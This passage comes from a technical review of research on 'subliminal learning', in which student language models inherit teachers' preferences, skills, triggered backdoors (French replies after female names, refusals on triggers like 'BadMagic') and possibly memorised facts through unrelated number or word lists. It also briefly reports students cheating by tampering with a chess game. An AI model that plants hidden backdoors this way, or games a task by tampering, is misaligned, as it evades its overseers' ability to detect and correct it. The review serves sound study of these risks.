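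The first-order argument doesn't need a teacher delta either. It needs only a small change in the teacher's outputs. Let J now describe how the outputs respond to the activations at some layer. Steering with v changes the outputs by Jv, and a gradient step on those activations would move them along JᵀJv. The inner product with v is

v · JᵀJv = ‖Jv‖²

which can't be negative. The student adjusts weights and not activations, so the guarantee doesn't carry over exactly, but it gives a reason to expect some movement along v. In Qwen, Blank and colleagues found a small, consistent component of this kind when they compared gradients on a cat-loving teacher's numbers with gradients on ordinary ones.

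This is also why their experiment with a fine-tuned teacher doesn't rule out copying. If a student's delta were 0.2 times its teacher's, and both deltas were small, all its activations would change by about 0.2 times as much as the teacher's, and its average change would be about 0.2 times the teacher's vector. The two vectors would point the same way, and adding or removing them would affect the preference as it did in the experiment.

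Distinguishing the two accounts requires a behaviour that an average doesn't capture. Suppose a teacher's delta moves an activation up by 1 on half the prompts and down by 1 on the rest. The average change is zero, so a student that learned only the average would learn nothing, while a partial copy of the delta would preserve some of the difference between the two groups of prompts. Skills and conditional rules are therefore better tests than a love of cats.

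### Rank, learning rate and full fine-tuning

Researchers disagree about when prompted teachers pass on their preferences. Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank, and that the rank with the most transfer depended on the animal. Students of a Qwen teacher prompted to love cats named cats in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% for the base model. The preference disappeared with full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

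However, they had used the same learning rate at every rank. Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with that rate, then tuned the rate separately for each rank. With tuned rates, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and declined steadily as the rank increased. At the shared rate, the low-rank students had barely changed, because their best learning rate was much higher.

So a low rank does help, at least with 10,000 training examples, but the peak at an intermediate rank came from the choice of learning rate. With 100,000 examples, the decline at higher ranks can be small. Amjith and colleagues found that the average gain in the trait's log-probability fell only from 3.87 at rank 8 to 3.42 at rank 256. Log-probability is a more sensitive measure than a count of answers, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

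Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent transfer either. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in Qwen, Llama or OLMo, in agreement with Nief and colleagues, but Morgulis and Hewitt found it in all four of their models when the teachers were steered. Prompted teachers can also pass on a trait under full fine-tuning. In the cross-modal study, two fully fine-tuned cat students increased the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points on one prompt, compared with 9.9 for the LoRA students.

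The amount of data could plausibly explain the difference. The failures came from prompted teachers and about 10,000 examples, whereas the successes had either a stronger signal or many more examples. A model that can adjust all its weights has more ways to fit the random quirks of a small sample, and LoRA's restrictions may keep the model closer to the pattern the examples share. If so, LoRA makes the transfer easier but does not cause it.

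Training length may explain a similar disagreement about Llama 3.1 8B. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in this model, while Hadley and Gultepe reported rates close to 100% for some animals with prompted teachers. Nief and colleagues' settings give about 450 weight updates, compared with 5,000 for Hadley and Gultepe, who also used three times as many examples. Other settings varied too, and no one has tested the effect of training length separately.

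### Does transfer need Adam?

The optimiser matters for the theory because the first-order argument assumes plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues found transfer with Adam but not with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even when they adjusted the learning rates so that both reached a similar training loss. They traced the failure to a small fraction of LoRA parameters with very large gradients, which dominate the updates under SGD. Transfer returned when they froze the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients and gave the rest the same step size.

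Nief and colleagues nevertheless got about as much transfer with SGD as with AdamW (a common version of Adam) and Muon (another optimiser). Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce the SGD result with the same settings. Morgulis and Hewitt also got transfer with SGD, using steered teachers and learning rates of 0.3 to 1, hundreds to thousands of times higher than their rates for Adam.

An optimiser like Adam is therefore not strictly necessary, although it is still disputed whether prompted teachers need it. Plain SGD may move in the right direction too slowly to produce a visible preference at ordinary learning rates. This would be a practical obstacle, but the first-order argument would still hold, because it guarantees only the direction and not the speed.

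### The system prompt as a switch

A preference learned under one system prompt may not appear under another. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using one of three system prompts. One introduced the model as Qwen, another introduced it as ChatGPT, and the third was empty. They then asked about favourite animals under each prompt. The table gives the highest share of answers naming a wolf across ranks from 2 to 256.

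| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 97.9% | 13.3% |
| Empty | 2.6% | 19.1% | 19.9% |

The highest figure in each row comes from the prompt used in training. The results for mismatched prompts are similar whatever the training prompt was, so they probably reflect each prompt's own effect on the model's answers. But matching the prompts doesn't guarantee success. Cat students trained and tested as ChatGPT named cats in at most 1.3% of answers.

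The team then switched the adapter on and off at particular tokens. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the preference for cats and eagles, and switching it off only at that word removed most of the preference. The effect came mainly from MLP layers in the first half of the network. When the system prompt was empty, the formatting tokens that mark conversation turns had the same effect as "Qwen".

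The rank-1 formula helps to explain this. The adapter adds v at a strength proportional to m · x, so it can have a large effect at "Qwen" and a small one at other tokens. This kind of transformer also processes each token using only the text up to that point. Because the system prompt comes first, the activations at "Qwen" are the same whether the user then asks for numbers or for a favourite animal. A change that the student learns there while training on numbers will therefore be present, unchanged, when someone asks about animals.

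This makes the student's change more conditional than an ordinary steering vector, which the experimenter adds regardless of the prompt. The partial-copy hypothesis must also allow for this dependence on the prompt, since a student may have a substantial component along its teacher's delta that has little effect until the prompt resembles the one used in training.

### Which numbers contain the signal?

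Two other accounts concern the data, not what the student learns from it. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed one of them, token entanglement. A language model computes a token's logit as the inner product of the model's final activations and a vector for that token. Because there are many more tokens than dimensions, these vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Moving the activations towards the vector for "owl" also raises the logit of any number whose vector points partly the same way, such as "087" in one of their examples. A student that learns to write "087" more often might also become more likely to say "owl".

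Schrodi and colleagues found that preferences still transferred when they excluded entangled tokens from the training data. They traced most of the signal to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. Ignoring these positions during training mostly stopped the transfer. Zhao and Zhong found that measures based on entangled tokens had correlations with transfer of between −0.13 and 0.44, and predicted it less well than steering did.

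Divergence tokens are consistent with either a copied delta or a learned vector. A small change in the teacher's activations or weights leaves the most likely token the same at most positions, but can change it where two numbers are almost equally likely. Those positions give the student most of its information about the change.

Hadley and Gultepe argue that a preference for owls makes some numbers more likely than others mostly because of accidental features of the weights, not meaningful associations such as the one between cats and nine lives. To test this, they added random noise to a base model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise had a standard deviation equal to 10% of each weight matrix's standard deviation in Gemma and 15% in Llama, where they left the attention weights unchanged. Transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in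 Llama, over ten random seeds, whereas noise should have reduced it if meaningful associations carried the signal.

The first-order argument predicts an increase of this kind. Suppose the teacher changes along v, which now stands for either a steering vector or a weight delta. The numbers change by Jv, and the strength of transfer is proportional to ‖Jv‖². If noise adds a random matrix N to J, with an average of zero, then on average

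same noise in both models: ‖Jv‖² + ‖Nv‖²

separate noise in each model: ‖Jv‖²

Shared noise creates the same new links between owls and numbers in the teacher and the student, so the student can use them. With separate noise, the student would lack the teacher's new links, so the noise should not help the transfer and would probably weaken it by making the two models less alike. Hadley and Gultepe did not run that comparison, which would show whether the gain depends on sharing the noise or just on having a noisier model.

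## Do learned skills and conditional rules pass through unrelated outputs?

Skills and conditional rules are a harder test of the partial-copy hypothesis than a love of cats. If a teacher's unrelated outputs conveyed only the rough direction of its fine-tuning, they could strengthen a behaviour the student already had but shouldn't teach it anything new. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with teachers that had learned skills and rules through fine-tuning. In the hardest case, what the teacher learned existed only in its delta, so the student had no other way to get it.

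### Predicting the outputs of a random network

For this case, the teacher learned to imitate a small neural network with random weights. The network takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50, passes them through two hidden layers of 16 units, and produces four outputs. Counting weights and biases, it has

(4 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 16 + 16) + (16 × 4 + 4) = 420

parameters. For the input [−4, −16, −3, 25], the right answer is 5, 6, −3, 3. No model could have seen this function in pre-training, because the researchers generated it at random.

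They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 50,000 examples, with rank-32 LoRA on the attention layers, and tested it on 3,000 new inputs. They measured performance by R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the correct answers from their mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that always answers with the mean, and below 0 for a worse one. If the correct answers are 0, 4, 8 and 12 and a model answers 3, 5, 7 and 9, its squared errors add up to 20. The squared distances of the correct answers from their mean add up to 80, so R² is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. The teacher scored 0.92, averaged over the four outputs. A linear fit, which predicts each output as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, scored 0.27.

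The teacher then continued 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary instructions. The team removed all prompts and replies that contained digits or words from the task's own prompt. The student, a fresh copy of the same base model, learned to match the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position. Those tokens could include digits even where the text had none, so the team also masked digits, number words and words such as "minus". Without this masking, the result would be much weaker evidence of transfer through unrelated outputs, because Tang and colleagues found that much of the transfer of an animal preference depended on the probabilities of animal names.

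The student scored 0.38. Two repeats with other random networks gave weaker results, which the paper reports in an appendix.

| Random network | Linear fit | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| First repeat | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Second repeat | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

Any score clearly above zero must come from the teacher, even if it is below the linear fit's, because the base model had no information about these networks. The linear fit used 50,000 correct examples, while the student never saw one. The repeats cast doubt on how much of the networks' nonlinear behaviour the students picked up, since one student beat the linear fit on one of the four outputs and the other on two, compared with three in the main experiment. A linear fit for four outputs is also just 20 numbers, so a student could get close to 0.27 with very little information.

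Nor does an R² of 0.38 mean that the student copied 38% of the function. Suppose its answers varied in exactly the right pattern but only c times as far from the mean. Its R² would then be

1 − (1 − c)²

which is 0.38 when c is about 0.21. Such a student would have an average absolute error of 4.3, or 79% of the 5.46 that comes from always answering with the mean. The real student's error was 3.73. So its answers weren't simply a muted version of the correct ones. More of them were close, and the rest were further off. This doesn't rule out a scaled-down delta, because a small change in a model's probabilities can switch it abruptly from one answer to another.

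### Why sampled text was not enough

A student trained on the words the teacher actually wrote, with otherwise identical settings, scored 0.00, so it had learned nothing useful about the function. But all its answers had the right format of four whole numbers separated by commas, which the base model produced for only 3 of the 3,000 inputs.

The format is much easier to pass on. The base model also produces valid answers when a prompt describes the format, so it already had the ability. The student had also practised writing comma-separated lists, although of words. A control student trained on the base model's word lists would show how much of the improvement came from the teacher, but the paper reports no such control for this task.

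Sampling noise may explain why the student did not learn the function itself. Chen and colleagues found that this noise mostly hides the parts of the teacher's change that barely affect the teacher's outputs. The details of an arbitrary function plausibly belong to those parts. If so, a much larger set of sampled text might still teach the function.

Preferences, too, transferred more consistently and with less training when Tang and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's probabilities. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, gave about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts. This suggests that a student can learn much of the teacher's change from a small number of texts when it has the teacher's probabilities at every position.

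### Counting letters

Each question in the letter-counting task asks how often a given letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words, many of them obscure. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher on 39,600 labelled examples. They then trained the student only on text sampled from the teacher in response to 11,000 ordinary instructions, leaving out anything about counting or spelling. Without fine-tuning, the base model got 27.3% of the questions right.

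| Where teacher and student had LoRA | Teacher | Student | Share of the teacher's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linear layers | 97.6% | 44.1% | 24% |
| Attention layers only | 95.2% | 59.8% | 48% |

A control student, trained on the base model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. The gain therefore came from the teacher, not from extra practice at following instructions. It isn't clear why attention-only adapters doubled the student's share, because the team changed both models' adapters together. Perhaps two models are more likely to store a change in the same place when they have fewer places to store it.

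The student of the random network learned a mapping that the base model could not have known, while the counting student improved at a task the base model already got right about a quarter of the time. That improvement may require much less from the training data. For instance, a model that tends to guess too low could improve by guessing higher, without counting any better. But prompts that warned the base model against guessing low or asked it to keep a running tally reached 29.8% at best, so a short instruction could not easily bring out what the student learned.

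The team also trained a model from a different family, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, on the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Nemotron can learn the task, since direct training on labelled examples raised its score to 80.9%. The result is consistent with transfer requiring a shared base, but Nemotron's low starting score could also explain it. The test has eleven equally common answers, from 0 to 10, so giving the same answer every time would score 9.1%. Nemotron therefore started close to chance, with almost no visible skill to strengthen, while Qwen started at 27.3%. A better test would use an unrelated model that starts at about Qwen's level.

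*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain when the teacher and student differed in size. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and had it write 3,000 number lists. Qwen3-0.6B scored 50.0% on the held-out test questions before training, 56.3% after training on those lists, and 47.4% after training on lists from a teacher without the ARC fine-tuning. As with the two sizes of Pythia, this gain can't come from a partial copy of the teacher's delta. Part of the gain may come from better handling of multiple-choice questions rather than greater skill at science.

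Most of the paper's other results are less informative. The ARC-trained Gemma-4B teacher scored 88.6%, slightly below its base model, so it had no improvement to pass on. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-0.6B scored only 1.5 points (about three questions) higher after training on number lists from a specially trained teacher than on lists from an ordinary one. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their settings just once. The ARC result is worth repeating, but it needs several runs before it counts as good evidence that skills transfer between different base models.

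### French after a female name

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, so a student has to learn both the behaviour and the condition. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned three teachers, all copies of Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French when the prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. On average, the teachers answered 95.5% of prompts with the female names used in training in French, and they never answered in French when the name was male or absent.

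Each teacher then continued lists of numbers from prompts that contained no names. The team discarded replies that the base model would have written identically, then kept the half most characteristic of the teacher, leaving about 90,000 replies per teacher. The team trained students to match the teacher's probabilities over the 29 tokens that occur in number lists, so the training targets never included the probability of a French word.

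The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with the same female names, 20.2% with new female names, and 17.3% with a new way of introducing the name. They never did so for male names or when no name was given. Individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, but these rates exaggerate the differences between them. An answer comes out in French only when French becomes more likely than English, so a slightly stronger tendency can produce many more French answers. The team also measured how much a female name, compared with a male one, raised the log-probability of a French answer relative to an English one. By this measure, the three students acquired 28%, 25% and 32% of their teachers' effect.

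The first-order argument implies that number lists written without names can teach a rule about names, as long as learning the rule also changed the numbers the teacher writes. The teachers' training included 2,057 questions without names, all answered in English. These examples taught the teachers not to switch language when there was no name, but did not train them to keep their numbers unchanged.

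The transfer was fragile, however. With rank-8 adapters on both the attention and MLP layers of teacher and student, French answers never exceeded 1.0%, and a rank-32 student did no better on the same data. Rank-1 adapters on all the layers gave 3.5%.

Transfer also worked with sampled numbers, but this run used 4.5 million replies instead of 90,000. The student first answered female names in French after about 3.4 million training examples. The rate of French answers reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the last checkpoint, and it stayed at zero for male names and no name. The fifty-fold difference in data doesn't show how much seeing probabilities helps, because this run also used a different kind of teacher and a rank-1 adapter, and it had only one student. The earlier students also went through their data 16 times, or 1.44 million examples in total, so the difference in training was much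 less than fifty-fold.

Other groups have had less success with backdoors. An informal post, *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, describes an experiment in which the behaviour passed weakly to the student and appeared whether or not the trigger was present. This would be expected if the student learned a general tendency towards the behaviour without the condition.

Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic" or the number 86465. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Students trained on sampled number lists or sampled answers refused 1.7% on average, slightly less than the base models' 2.2%. But the students saw only 3,000 examples. The French backdoor appeared through sampled text only with more than a thousand times as many, so this result is weak evidence about what would happen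 with a larger dataset.

Training the students to match the teacher's probabilities worked better. Across four students and four triggers, refusals averaged 9.9% when the prompts asked for numbers and 31.0% when they were ordinary questions. The highest rate, 85.5%, came with ordinary questions and a trigger made of common words ("name", "difference" and "many") that also occur in the students' training data. At each position, the students matched the probabilities of the teacher's 1,000 most likely tokens, which could include the opening words of a refusal. Some of this transfer may therefore have come directly from those words' probabilities. The French experiment, by contrast, excluded every token that wasn't part of a number list.

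In *Homeopathic Learning*, a follow-up by an overlapping team (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), student models learned from sampled number lists to reply in German to users called Michael, but that name appeared in the training prompts.

### Could a prompt or a single vector do the same?

If students learn only a steering vector, as Blank and colleagues propose for prompted teachers, some vector should reproduce these skills. Dubiński and colleagues first tried to reproduce them with prompts. On the random network, a prompt describing the task and answer format gave an average error of 28.62, far worse than the 5.46 from always answering with the mean. Describing the network's architecture reduced the error to 12.30, and including 128 worked examples reduced it to 5.59. For letter counting, worked examples made the base model less accurate.

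They then trained a steering vector with 2,048 entries directly on labelled examples of each task. They added it to the output of one MLP block at the last token of the prompt. For the random network, they tried every layer, chose the best one, and tuned the training settings. They tested the vector and the subliminal student on the usual inputs, on inputs with 0.5 added to every number, and on the usual inputs written out in English words. All scores are R².

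| Inputs | Linear fit | Fitted vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Whole numbers plus 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Numbers written as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The vector did as well as the student on familiar inputs but much worse on the changed ones, where the student's score fell roughly in line with the teacher's. The student had 41% of the teacher's R² on whole numbers, 41% on the shifted numbers and 33% on the written-out ones. A partial copy of the teacher's delta could well produce the student's results, because it would process the numbers the way the teacher does. The vector seems to be a narrower solution that depends on the format of the examples.

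Letter counting gave a similar result. The best vector scored 48.8%, more than the student with adapters on all layers (44.1%) but less than the attention-only student (59.8%). On questions where the right answer was between 11 and 15, outside the range in the teacher's training data, the vector scored 0.0% and the attention-only student 11.1%. The student's score shows that its answers could go above 10, which the vector's apparently could not. It isn't strong evidence of accurate counting, because always answering "11" would score 20% if the five answers were equally common.

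The vector's success on whole numbers is as important as its failures, because it shows that an arbitrary skill is not automatically too complex for steering. One constant vector partly produced a skill that the base model had never seen and that no prompt could produce. This is less surprising given that the vector has 2,048 adjustable numbers and the random network has only 420. The base model also already represents the input numbers in many ways, and the vector can change how later layers combine them.

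A constant vector can also produce a conditional rule. Suppose a model's tendency to answer in French is

max(0, f + v − 1)

where f is 1 if the prompt contains a female name and 0 otherwise, and v is the amount of steering. With v = 0, the tendency is zero in both cases. With v = 1, it is 1 for female names and still zero for everything else. The steering is the same for every prompt, but it has an effect only where the name has already brought the unit close to its threshold.

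In the backdoor experiment with sampled numbers, the teacher was the base model with a steering vector added at one layer to supply the rule. This teacher had no fine-tuning delta to copy, but its student still learned to answer in French only after female names. In the chess experiment, where the only way to win was to tamper with the game, students of another steered teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the base model.

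### How far the results support a copied delta

The random-network experiment is the best evidence so far that part of what a delta encodes can pass through unrelated outputs. It rules out the idea that subliminal learning only selects among behaviours the base model already has. The two weaker repeats don't change this, but they make it harder to say how much of a function a student can typically recover.

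The student recovered the function, but not necessarily by moving along the teacher's delta. It could have encoded the same function in different weight changes, as students in on-policy distillation seem to do. Dubiński and colleagues did not compare the weights, although doing so would be easier here than in most experiments because the teacher and student had adapters of the same rank on the same layers.

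The steering comparison also falls well short of ruling out the rival account. The team tried only vectors added at one layer and one token position, whereas Blank and colleagues added a student's vector at every layer when they tested whether it produced a preference. Several vectors at different layers might generalise better. The fitted vector and the student also learned from different material. The vector was trained on 48,000 labelled examples, repeated 16 times, all with whole numbers written as digits, which may have made it depend on that format. The student was never trained on the task. A fairer comparison would train the vector on the teacher's word lists, using the same probabilities as the student.

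Dubiński and colleagues present their results as an existence proof and make no general claim about when such transfer happens. No student matched its teacher, and the gap was widest where the base model began with no ability. They note that the tasks are artificial and that developers don't normally restrict LoRA to attention layers, although training on a teacher's probabilities is common. Real distillation data would also be larger and more varied, and might overlap in meaning with the skill, which could make transfer stronger.

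One could test whether the student learned a partial copy of the random-network teacher's delta by scaling that delta down until the teacher scored 0.38 on whole numbers, then testing the weakened teacher on the shifted and written-out numbers. If it scored close to the student's 0.29 and 0.16 and made mistakes on the same inputs, a uniformly weakened delta would be a good description of what the student learned. If the mistakes differed, the student must have recovered some parts of the delta better than others or found its own way to compute the function.

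## Could facts held in the delta come along?

No one seems to have published the obvious test, which is to fine-tune a teacher on a phone book, train a student on the teacher's lists of unrelated words, and ask the student for the phone numbers. Tang and colleagues trained some of their teachers on invented documents, a common way to teach a model facts, but measured only whether preferences passed to the students. For now, any answer has to rest on theory and on experiments that address related questions.

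### Why some transfer is plausible

Deltas can hold facts, and the first-order argument applies whether the teacher learned a preference for owls or memorised a thousand phone numbers. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a student learned part of a random network's function, which its base model could not have contained.

That experiment is weaker support than it first appears, because the teacher's training examples all helped determine the same 420 parameters. The numbers in a phone book follow no underlying rule, so learning one doesn't help with learning the next.

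Lists of numbers could in principle carry the 33,000 bits in a phone book of 1,000 entries. The information that sampled text contains about a teacher's facts can't exceed the total divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the base model's, added up over the text. Results from Hu and colleagues give a rough idea of its size. On number lists written by animal-loving teachers, the base model's average penalty was 0.516 with its default system prompt and 0.410 with the teacher's prompt. If these are penalties per token, the difference is about 0.15 bits per token, so 10,000 lists of 30 tokens each could carry at most

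300,000 × 0.15 ≈ 46,000 bits

The phone book would fit only if the lists from a teacher that holds facts diverged as much from the base model's, and if nearly all of that divergence gave the student information about phone numbers, and both are unlikely. But ten phone numbers need only about 330 bits, less than 1% of the limit, so bandwidth alone doesn't rule out the transfer of a few facts.

### Why individual facts may get lost

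The theorem by Cloud and colleagues covers the teacher's total training loss, so a student can get worse at one fact while improving overall. How often this happens depends on how many facts there are and how many independent ways the unrelated outputs can change.

Let gᵢ be the weight change that best teaches fact i, and suppose the teacher's delta Δ is the sum of these changes for N facts. The student's first step then improves fact i in proportion to

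(Jgᵢ) · (JΔ) = ‖Jgᵢ‖² + sum over the other facts j of (Jgᵢ) · (Jgⱼ)

The first term comes from the fact's own effect on the unrelated outputs and can't be negative. The rest is interference from the other facts, which can help or hurt. If all the facts affect the outputs equally strongly, but in random directions within a space of k dimensions, the interference is typically √(N/k) times as large as the first term.

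With 1,000 facts and 100 dimensions, the interference is about three times as large as a fact's own signal, and only about 62% of the facts become more likely. With 10,000 dimensions, nearly all do. In both cases the average over the whole phone book rises, because the increase is proportional to ‖JΔ‖².

Facts may also have very little effect on unrelated outputs. Jane Doe's phone number is relevant only when someone asks about her, and fine-tuning could add it while barely changing the model's other outputs. In an earlier example, about 2,400 draws were enough to detect a change of 0.01 in one token's probability. Detecting a change of 0.001 would take a hundred times as many, or about 240,000. Dubiński and colleagues' student learned nothing useful about the random network from sampled words, so transferring facts would probably require the teacher's probabilities or an enormous amount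 of text.

Another objection is that transfer was strongest with attention-only adapters, which store less than MLP adapters. This matters less, because attention adapters can still store a lot. In Tan and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an attention adapter memorised 0.53 bits per trainable weight. At that rate, a million weights could hold about 16,000 phone numbers.

### A quarter of a fact

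A student could learn a good deal about a fact and still give the wrong answer every time. Suppose the base model prefers a wrong answer to the correct one by 4 logits. Fine-tuning teaches the teacher the fact, so that the correct answer now leads by 6. The total change is 10 logits, and a student that recovers a fraction c of it has a lead of

−4 + 10c

If only these two answers are plausible, the probability of the correct one is 1/(1 + e^−lead).

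| Share of the change recovered | Lead of the correct answer (logits) | Probability of the correct answer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | −4 | 1.8% | Wrong |
| 10% | −3 | 4.7% | Wrong |
| 25% | −1.5 | 18% | Wrong |
| 40% | 0 | 50% | Tie |
| 50% | 1 | 73% | Correct |
| 100% (teacher) | 6 | 99.8% | Correct |

A student that recovers a quarter of the change is ten times as likely as the base model to answer correctly when its replies are sampled. But many tests use only the model's most likely answer, and on those the student scores zero on exact match, just like the base model. A null result on exact match therefore doesn't rule out partial transfer.

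Amjith and colleagues found a case like this with preferences. Students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as an animal they love, but they gave it a higher log-probability than the base model did.

The threshold depends on how much higher the base model's logit is for another answer. It would be high for a false statement such as "Paris is in Italy", because the base model strongly favors the true answer. For one digit of an invented phone number, the base model should give all the candidates similar logits. If it favors a wrong digit over the right one by 0.5 logits and the teacher favors the right one by 6, the student needs to recover only 0.5/6.5, or about 8%, of the change.

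A student that gives each correct digit of a ten-digit phone number a probability of 33%, compared with 10% for a blind guess, will produce the whole number about once in 65,000 attempts. Its log-probability for the number would still have risen by about 12 nats, or 17 of the 33 bits needed to specify the number. The transfer would therefore be much easier to detect by measuring log-probability than by counting correct phone numbers.

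### Passwords in a system prompt

The closest thing to a direct test is an informal experiment posted online. The experimenter gave teacher models, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, a system prompt listing eight passwords, each a random identifier (UUID). Students with an empty system prompt were trained to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary instructions and replies. The experimenter then asked questions such as "what is password2?" and measured the log-probability of the correct identifier.

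The students gave the correct passwords no more probability than random identifiers they had no way of knowing. Their log-probabilities stayed around −100. A standard random UUID contains 122 random bits, so a model that knew the format and gave every valid UUID equal probability would score about −85 in natural logarithms. This test used log-probabilities, so it should have detected partial transfer that an exact-match test would miss.

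In a follow-up that used short, ordinary words as passwords, some information did transfer. Transfer was much stronger when the prompt presented a word as something the teacher liked than when it presented the same word as a password. Larger models also showed more transfer. The replies were fixed texts that may have been related to the words, so some of the transfer may have been ordinary distillation.

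The passwords were in the teacher's prompt, not its weights, so there was no delta to copy. A model can ignore a list of passwords in its prompt while it answers a question about cooking, but fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other text. The experiment is evidence against the idea that students absorb everything their teachers have access to, but it is less informative about facts learned through fine-tuning.

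In theory, the teacher's outputs identify even a prompt like this one. Hu and colleagues show that the system prompt that generated the data has a lower expected penalty on it than any other prompt, provided that different prompts always give at least slightly different probabilities. With enough data, one could therefore tell two password lists apart, but in practice the difference in probabilities may be far too small to measure.

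Their experiments also show that a student can fail to learn something that is present in its data. Their method, SALVE, searches for a system prompt that would make the data more likely. It sometimes identified the teacher's favourite animal even when students trained on that data showed no new preference. Some of these students acquired the preference after the team added meaningless tokens to their system prompts or trained only their embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens. A null result with one kind of student may therefore reflect how it was trained, though they tried this only with preferences.

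### When the training questions are about the facts

Transferring facts can be difficult even when the training questions ask about them. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) taught models random lookup tables. Each table gives an output digit for each of the 100 pairs of input digits. A question combines two four-digit numbers digit by digit, so answering it takes four lookups.

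The student could recall 20 tables. One teacher, trained further from the student's weights, could also recall five new ones. Another could recall only the original 20 but could combine them in more complicated calculations. Each student learned by on-policy distillation, using questions about what its teacher had learned. The results are averages over four models.

| What the teacher had learned | Student's accuracy | Control student's accuracy |
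|---|---|---|
| New tables, tested with single lookup questions | 13.1% | 0.03% |
| New ways to combine known tables, tested on unfamiliar calculations | 79.1% | 0.7% |

Exact match makes the first result look worse than it is. A student that knew 60% of the entries in the new tables and always got the rest wrong would answer only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the questions correctly. The best of the four models, Gemma-2-2B, scored 33%, which by the same calculation corresponds to knowing about 76% of the entries. The students may therefore have learned a substantial part of the tables.

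The type of penalty also mattered. Logit distillation, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the teacher's probabilities. Tang and Yang's main experiments minimised the reverse divergence, which averages over the student's:

forward: Σ p(v) log (p(v)/q(v))

reverse: Σ q(v) log (q(v)/p(v))

If the student gives the correct answer almost no probability, the reverse penalty barely pushes the student towards it. In the earlier example with two answers, the base model's logit for the correct answer is 4 below its logit for the other answer, while the teacher's is 6 above. The gradient on the difference between the student's two logits is then 0.98 with the forward penalty and 0.18 with the reverse penalty. If the base model's logit for the correct answer is 9 below instead, the gradients are 1.00 and 0.002. A skill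 that recombines steps the student can already do is less likely to have this problem.

Switching to the forward penalty restored much of the factual transfer, whether the student or the teacher generated the text on which the two were compared. The paper's title therefore applies to the reverse penalty, not to distillation in general. Subliminal-learning experiments normally use the forward penalty or its sampled equivalent, which makes it slightly more likely that facts would transfer. But the questions in those experiments, unlike Tang and Yang's, are not about the facts.

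### Recovering facts the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, came closer to subliminal learning by testing students on memorised items that were missing from the students' training data. They gave random labels from three classes to points on a plane and trained a small teacher network to memorise them. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on 60% of the points got about 50% of the remaining labels right. A student trained only on the labels got about 30%, no better than chance.

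Another experiment used as its teacher a small transformer that had memorised 3,830 sums but hadn't yet learned the general rule. The sums wrapped around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Students trained on enough of the teacher's probabilities correctly answered all the memorised sums held back from their training. On sums the teacher had never learned, they did no better than the teacher. The students had therefore recovered the memorised answers without learning the general rule.

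A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it has 1,600 weights and has memorised random yes-or-no labels for 2,500 inputs. Its logit for each input is a weighted sum of the input's 1,600 components, so each logit gives the student one equation with the 1,600 weights as unknowns. With 1,600 independent equations, the student can solve for every weight and reproduce all 2,500 labels, including at least 900 it never saw.

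Those 1,600 inputs could just as well be random instead of memorised, and then the student would recover the facts from unrelated outputs. In a linear classifier, though, every weight affects almost every output. A language model can produce far more equations, but if the weights that store a fact hardly affect lists of words, the student could learn almost nothing about that fact from equations based on those lists.

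The exact probabilities also matter. In the experiment with sums, students recovered the most when Behrens and Zdeborová raised the softmax temperature to 10, which flattens the probabilities and gives more weight to the teacher's less likely answers. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities were close to plain labels and the student's performance no longer depended on its teacher. Students also recovered some held-out random associations from a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, but in all these experiments the training items were of the same kind as the held-out ones.

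Knowledge acquired this way may not last. In *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026), student models learned from several teachers in turn and picked up some knowledge of domains absent from their own training data, but they often lost it while learning from later teachers. This knowledge concerned whole domains, and individual facts could be at least as easy to lose.

### Imitating a stronger model

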